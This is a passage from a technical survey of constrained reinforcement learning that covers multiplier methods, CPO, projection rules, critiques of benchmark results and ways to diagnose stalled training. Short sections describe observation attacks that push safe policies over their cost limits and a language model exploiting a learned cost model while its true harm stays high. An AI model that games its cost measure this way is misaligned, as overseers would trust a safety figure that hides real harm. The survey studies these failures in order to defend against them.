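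In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) point out that the policy gradient's cost term grows in proportion to λ, which can destabilise training. A common remedy divides the whole Lagrangian by 1 + λ, but at λ = 99 this gives the objective a weight of only 0.01. So and Fan instead use the epigraph form, which subtracts its target, so changing the target does not change the scale of the gradients. They report controllers at least as safe as those of existing methods on tasks that include a simulated F16 jet. Their constraint forbids any violation, which is the worst case for a multiplier because λ can then never fall.

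Updating λ more aggressively causes a different problem. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier between zero and a cap is zero when the cost is below the limit and the cap when the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this bang-bang switching and notes that it occurs even with exact cost estimates. A quadratic penalty on λ makes the response continuous, but λ still stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, and late cost estimates delay the correction. The paper proposes a response that also uses the variance of the cost across recent episodes, so that λ can rise before a violation.

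A constraint that applies in every state should in theory have a multiplier that varies with the state and action. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier worked in practice because it grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint.

### Projection and trust regions

Gradient projection uses no stored multiplier. Let g be the direction that improves the objective fastest and h the direction that lowers the constraint cost fastest. If their inner product is negative, the rule removes the part of g that opposes h:

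g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

For g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1), the inner product is −2 and ‖h‖² is 2, so g′ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). This step is perpendicular to h. To first order, it improves the objective and leaves the constraint cost unchanged.

If h = (−1, 0), then g′ = (2, 0) + 2(−1, 0) = (0, 0), and the policy stops moving. When the two directions are exactly opposed, the policy is stationary for the Lagrangian, here at λ = 2. If the policy also meets the limit exactly, it is a KKT point, and under the premises of the optimality proofs it is optimal. Away from the limit, it is not a KKT point, and the rule should not stop there. In the one-state problem, the two directions are opposed at every p, so a learner that always projects stays wherever it starts. If it starts at p = 0.1, it leaves most of its budget unused, and if it starts at p = 0.9, it exceeds the limit by 0.4. With a neural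 network, even a KKT point may be much worse than another feasible policy.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the unnecessary stalls by accounting for the distance to the limit. At each iteration, it replaces the objective and the constraint cost with linear approximations. It then looks for the best step that keeps the approximate cost within the limit and stays inside a trust region, which bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies.

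Suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 1, with g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1) as before. When the policy is at the cost limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), the same direction as projection gives. With 0.5 of the cost budget unused, the best step is (0.91, 0.41), which uses up the remaining budget. If h is instead (−1, 0), directly opposed to g, and 0.5 is unused, the step is (0.5, 0) instead of zero. When no step in the trust region satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

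The linear approximation can still let the true cost exceed its limit. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the excess after solving such a subproblem exactly by

√(2ε) γδ/(1 − γ)²

when the subproblem has a feasible solution. Here ε is the size of the trust region, and δ is the largest expected one-step change in cost that the new policy causes in any state. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 140. A cost of at most 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

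### Conflict-averse methods

Projection methods came to reinforcement learning from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks whose gradients can conflict. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) classifies the later methods by which gradients conflict. GradS handles conflicts among several safety constraints, CoMOGA among several objectives, and PCRPO between reward and safety. PCRPO also has a slack mechanism and switches softly between its update rules. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the conflict between reward and cost near the cost limit. The conflict matters less when a policy has unused budget, because the policy can then take a step that raises its cost without exceeding the limit.

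*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments, on a method called CoMOGA. At each step, CoMOGA looks for the smallest parameter change that improves every objective by a required amount and keeps every linearised cost within its limit. If the current policy violates a limit, CoMOGA drops the objectives and uses only the cost conditions.

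Kim and colleagues trained two-legged and four-legged robots to follow velocity commands while saving energy, with constraints on body balance, the height of the centre of mass and the timing of foot contacts. The sets of policies were compared by hypervolume, which grows as the policies achieve better combinations of the objectives. Over five seeds, CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on both robots and met all the constraints. It also had the highest hypervolume in four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning. Two of the three baselines violated a constraint in at least one of these tasks. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume in three of six tasks without constraints.

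The CoMOGA paper attributes the gains to avoiding conflict, but the baselines also handle constraints differently. An ablation combined CAGrad, a conflict-averse method from multi-task learning, with Lagrange multipliers. This version violated the height constraint on the four-legged robot. On the two-legged robot it met all the limits, but with a much lower hypervolume than CoMOGA, so avoiding conflict was not enough on its own. A cleaner test would keep CoMOGA's treatment of the constraints and replace only its rule for combining the objectives with a weighted sum. The plots also shade only a quarter of the standard deviation around each mean, so the runs varied more than they appear to.

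More recent work applies the idea in other settings. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves conflicts between reward and cost when choosing exploratory actions, before any update to the network. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) combines the reward and cost gradients when learning from a fixed dataset, and cites a result that combining them this way steadily improves convex objectives. The result does not apply directly here because the objectives are not convex in the policy parameters.

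*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) trains several agents together and ignores the objective in any state where the constraint term indicates danger. The paper reports that its gradient projection improved performance, although the researchers could not guarantee that the supporting theorem's conditions held. The weight on the constraint term still involved a trade-off between safety and performance, so the researchers started it at 1 and doubled it after 50% and again after 75% of training.

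### Safety-Gymnasium results

In their May 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian method on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for running but has a limit of 25 on a cost related to its speed. They solved the subproblems with either PPO or softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), another policy gradient method. They ran each method with five seeds and 10 million samples per run. The table gives the final policies' return and excess over the cost limit. A negative excess means the policy met the limit on average.

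| Method | Ant: return | Ant: excess | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: excess | Hopper: return | Hopper: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 3,202 ± 79 | −2.7 ± 5.7 | 2,933 ± 70 | −0.7 ± 3.3 | 1,687 ± 8 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 3,043 ± 161 | 2.4 ± 5.5 | 2,934 ± 21 | −7.1 ± 1.9 | 1,644 ± 45 | −9.9 ± 2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 ± 52 | −5.0 ± 2.5 | 3,010 ± 37 | −7.7 ± 3.3 | 1,675 ± 43 | −6.6 ± 9.1 |
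| CPO | 3,011 ± 124 | −11.3 ± 5.1 | 2,686 ± 419 | 6.2 ± 31.4 | 1,683 ± 41 | 3.9 ± 23.1 |

PPO-Lagrangian had the highest mean return on Ant and HalfCheetah, and the SPMA version was slightly ahead on Hopper. Most of the intervals overlap, which supports the paper's claim of comparable performance. Lu and colleagues also say the SPMA version satisfied the constraints most consistently, with lower mean and tail violations. Their figures don't support this in the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian, which had the lower mean cost in all three tasks and the lower worst-case cost in two.

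CPO's average violations come from very few runs. The reported percentiles are consistent with five runs per task, each averaged over ten episodes. If so, one HalfCheetah run exceeded the limit by 68.6 and another by 1.2, while the other three averaged about 13 below it. On Hopper, one run exceeded the limit by 50.1 and the other four met it. A failure in one run out of five matters a lot for safety, but five runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it happens.

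The comparison also treats CPO less favourably, because Lu and colleagues searched a grid of settings for every other method but used one fixed configuration for CPO. They also removed a common heuristic from the baselines, scaling the objective by the multiplier, because it has no theoretical support. In the neural-network version of their own method, they tuned the multiplier's step size separately, although their theorem ties it to the penalty weight.

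Sun and colleagues tested their method, FCPO, on eight tasks with the same cost limit of 25. FCPO combines a trust region with a penalty on constraint violations. It had the highest return in all eight tasks and met the limit in six. The largest gain was on Swimmer, where its return was 147, compared with 39 for CPO, and its cost was also lower. Its average cost exceeded the limit on PointGoal (29.8) and CarGoal (31.4), in which a robot has to reach targets among randomly placed obstacles.

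For the main results table, Sun and colleagues trained each model once and evaluated it under ten seeds, so the spread in the table does not include variation between training runs. Even for a single trained policy, the costs are uncertain. On PointGoal, FCPO's average cost exceeds the limit by 4.8, but the standard deviation of 26 across ten evaluations gives that average a standard error of 8.2. On the two Circle tasks, FCPO's average costs are below the limit by less than two standard errors. The table lists identical returns and costs for CPO and another baseline, P3O, on CarCircle, which may be a copying error.

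The evaluation also changes the policy. Sun and colleagues train with random actions but switch off the randomness for evaluation. On PointCircle, the return was about 47 in training and 96 in evaluation. Switching off the randomness is reasonable for a robot that will run without exploration noise, but the evaluation then does not measure the policy that the gradient method was optimising. In the one-state problem, for example, a learner that ends at p = 0.51 is nearly optimal, but always taking its more likely action would give p = 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.5.

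### Tuning the multiplier

The best step size for the policy depends on the current multiplier λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this by running PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car with λ held fixed. A learning rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but 0.0003 did better at λ = 5. The gradient of J_0 + λJ_1 can change faster when λ is large, so a safe step has to be smaller.

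They propose two rules, 0.001/(λ + 3) and 0.015/(λ + 6)². The first gives 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5, in line with the experiment. Their derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy parameters, which they acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning. In the one-state problem, the Lagrangian is completely flat at the best multiplier.

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues multiplied a constant learning rate and both adaptive rules by each of eight factors between 0.2 and 4. They ran each setting five times with a cost limit of 10.

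| Rule | Mean return over eight settings | Mean return without the smallest | Settings with average cost above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 527 | 3 |
| 0.001/(λ + 3) | 529 | 533 | 4 |
| 0.015/(λ + 6)² | 531 | 534 | 3 |

The adaptive rules made the return less sensitive to tuning, although more than half of their advantage came from the comparison with the smallest constant rate, at which the policy learned too slowly. The adaptive rules did not make the policy more likely to stay within the limit.

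Other researchers change the multiplier update itself. The PID Lagrangian method removed the oscillations in the small random CMDP but settled far from the optimum. Sun and colleagues found that it still oscillated in their more complex tasks, with an average cost of 36.5 and a standard deviation of 50.3 on the humanoid. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control problem and adds an estimate of outside disturbances to the update. The paper reports less oscillation than earlier methods and shows that the PID and ordinary updates are special cases of its update.

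The size of a useful multiplier also varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that adjusts its multiplier from episode to episode after training. To cap the multiplier, the researchers tried fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its unconstrained level. The cap was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two tasks and 30 in two others. A rule based only on return doesn't ensure that the cap exceeds the best multiplier. The average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the cap was probably high enough in most runs. However, an average over tasks and three seeds can hide individual runs that reached the cap.

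### Adversarial observations and dynamics

An attacker may be able to make a safe policy unsafe by altering only what the agent observes. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Zuxin Liu and colleagues tested one attacker that altered observations to maximise the constraint cost and another that altered them to maximise the reward. The second attack was surprisingly effective. A constrained policy usually gives up some reward to stay within its limit, so pushing it towards higher reward also pushes it over the limit. The return stays high, so monitoring the return alone would not reveal the violation. Training PPO-Lagrangian against these attackers gave the lowest costs under attack while keeping returns high in most tasks.

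These experiments test robustness to particular attackers that researchers trained or optimised, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. They also do not show whether the training reached a stationary point of the worst-case problem.

With adversarial dynamics, a fair test has to search for the worst environment for each cost separately after training. In the earlier job example, a single adversary for the whole Lagrangian missed the robot's violation on slippery floors.

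### Language models with separate reward and cost models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off when they want answers that are helpful but not harmful. In the 2023 paper *Safe RLHF*, Josef Dai and colleagues collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Over three rounds, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model using PPO with an adaptive multiplier. The adaptive multiplier balanced the two goals better than fixed weights, which tended to favour one at the expense of the other.

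The limit in this method applies to the average cost over prompts, so very cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. For example, if a positive score means harm and the average must not exceed zero, a model that scores −1 on 90 prompts and 5 on ten prompts averages −0.4 and meets the limit. Xiyue Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in a 2024 paper on rectified policy optimization. Better convergence would not solve the problem, because it comes from the constraint itself. Their method instead penalises violations prompt by prompt, and they report that it produces safer models than strong baselines do.

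A learned cost model adds another source of error. Training favours answers that the cost model gives low scores, including harmful answers whose scores are too low. The multiplier can settle and the measured cost can meet its limit while the true rate of harmful answers stays too high. Detecting this requires new human judgements of the final model's answers.

### Finding out why training has stalled

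If a robot's return stops improving while its cost is still above the limit, training may have reached a bad stationary point, or the policy may be cycling. The critics may also be inaccurate, or the agent may never visit the states it needs to learn about. The return curve can look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires a few measurements beyond the benchmark results above.

The first step is to check that the violation is real by freezing the policy and running fresh episodes. With a standard deviation of 26, as for FCPO on PointGoal, it takes about 108 evaluations to separate an excess of 5 from zero by two standard errors. The frozen policy should stay stochastic, because making it deterministic would change the policy and could make its cost differ from the training cost.

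The multiplier λ can be used to check the cost estimates. With ordinary gradient updates of step size η and no cap, the average measured excess over the cost limit across T updates is at most (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT). For η = 0.01, a steady excess of 5 must therefore raise λ by at least 25 over 500 updates. If λ stayed flat and below its cap, the learner's cost estimates were within the limit on average. A violation in fresh episodes then suggests that those estimates are wrong. If λ is at its cap, the obvious next test is to raise the cap.

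Plotting the cost and multiplier of each run separately can reveal cycles that averaging hides. For example, five runs that oscillate with evenly spaced phases have a flat average. In a cycle like the one in the one-state problem, the multiplier λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. If λ has no cap, a cycle cannot keep the long-run average cost above the limit, because λ would keep rising. A cycle can therefore explain why the final policy violates the limit, but not why every checkpoint does.

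If λ keeps rising and the constraint cost doesn't fall, a useful test is to restart from the stalled policy and train only to lower that cost. If the cost then drops below the limit, it had a usable gradient, and the problem was how the algorithm combined the two goals. If it doesn't, the policy may be stuck, as in the two-state problem with a shared parameter.

Estimating the gradient from larger batches can test whether a policy is at a stationary point. Quadrupling the batch size halves the sampling noise. If the size of the estimated gradient also halves, most of it was noise and the true gradient is close to zero. If the estimate levels off, the policy is not at a stationary point, and the step size, clipping or projection may be limiting its progress. Computing the gradient from complete episodes, without the critics, shows whether the critics change its direction. A small gradient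 is still weak evidence of a good policy, because nearly deterministic policies have small gradients almost everywhere.

Poor exploration can produce a zero gradient even when the critics are accurate in every state the agent visits. In the seven-square example, the agent never reaches the square that matters. This is easy to test in a simulator, where some episodes can start in states that a better policy visits. If training then improves, poor exploration was the problem. If it does not, one can train the same network to imitate the better policy. If that works, the network can represent a better policy that gradient training failed to find.

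Such measurements would help explain FCPO's results on CarGoal. Sun and colleagues varied its penalty weight from 5 to 40, and the average cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9, always above the limit of 25. They attribute the difficulty of this task to sparse rewards and changing obstacle layouts. FCPO's update formulas imply that the penalty weight is also the cap on its multiplier. If the multiplier carries over between iterations and reached the cap in every run, then an eightfold increase in the weight on the cost barely changed the average cost, which would suggest a trap or poor exploration. If the multiplier stayed below 5 in every run, the cost estimates used in training were probably too low.
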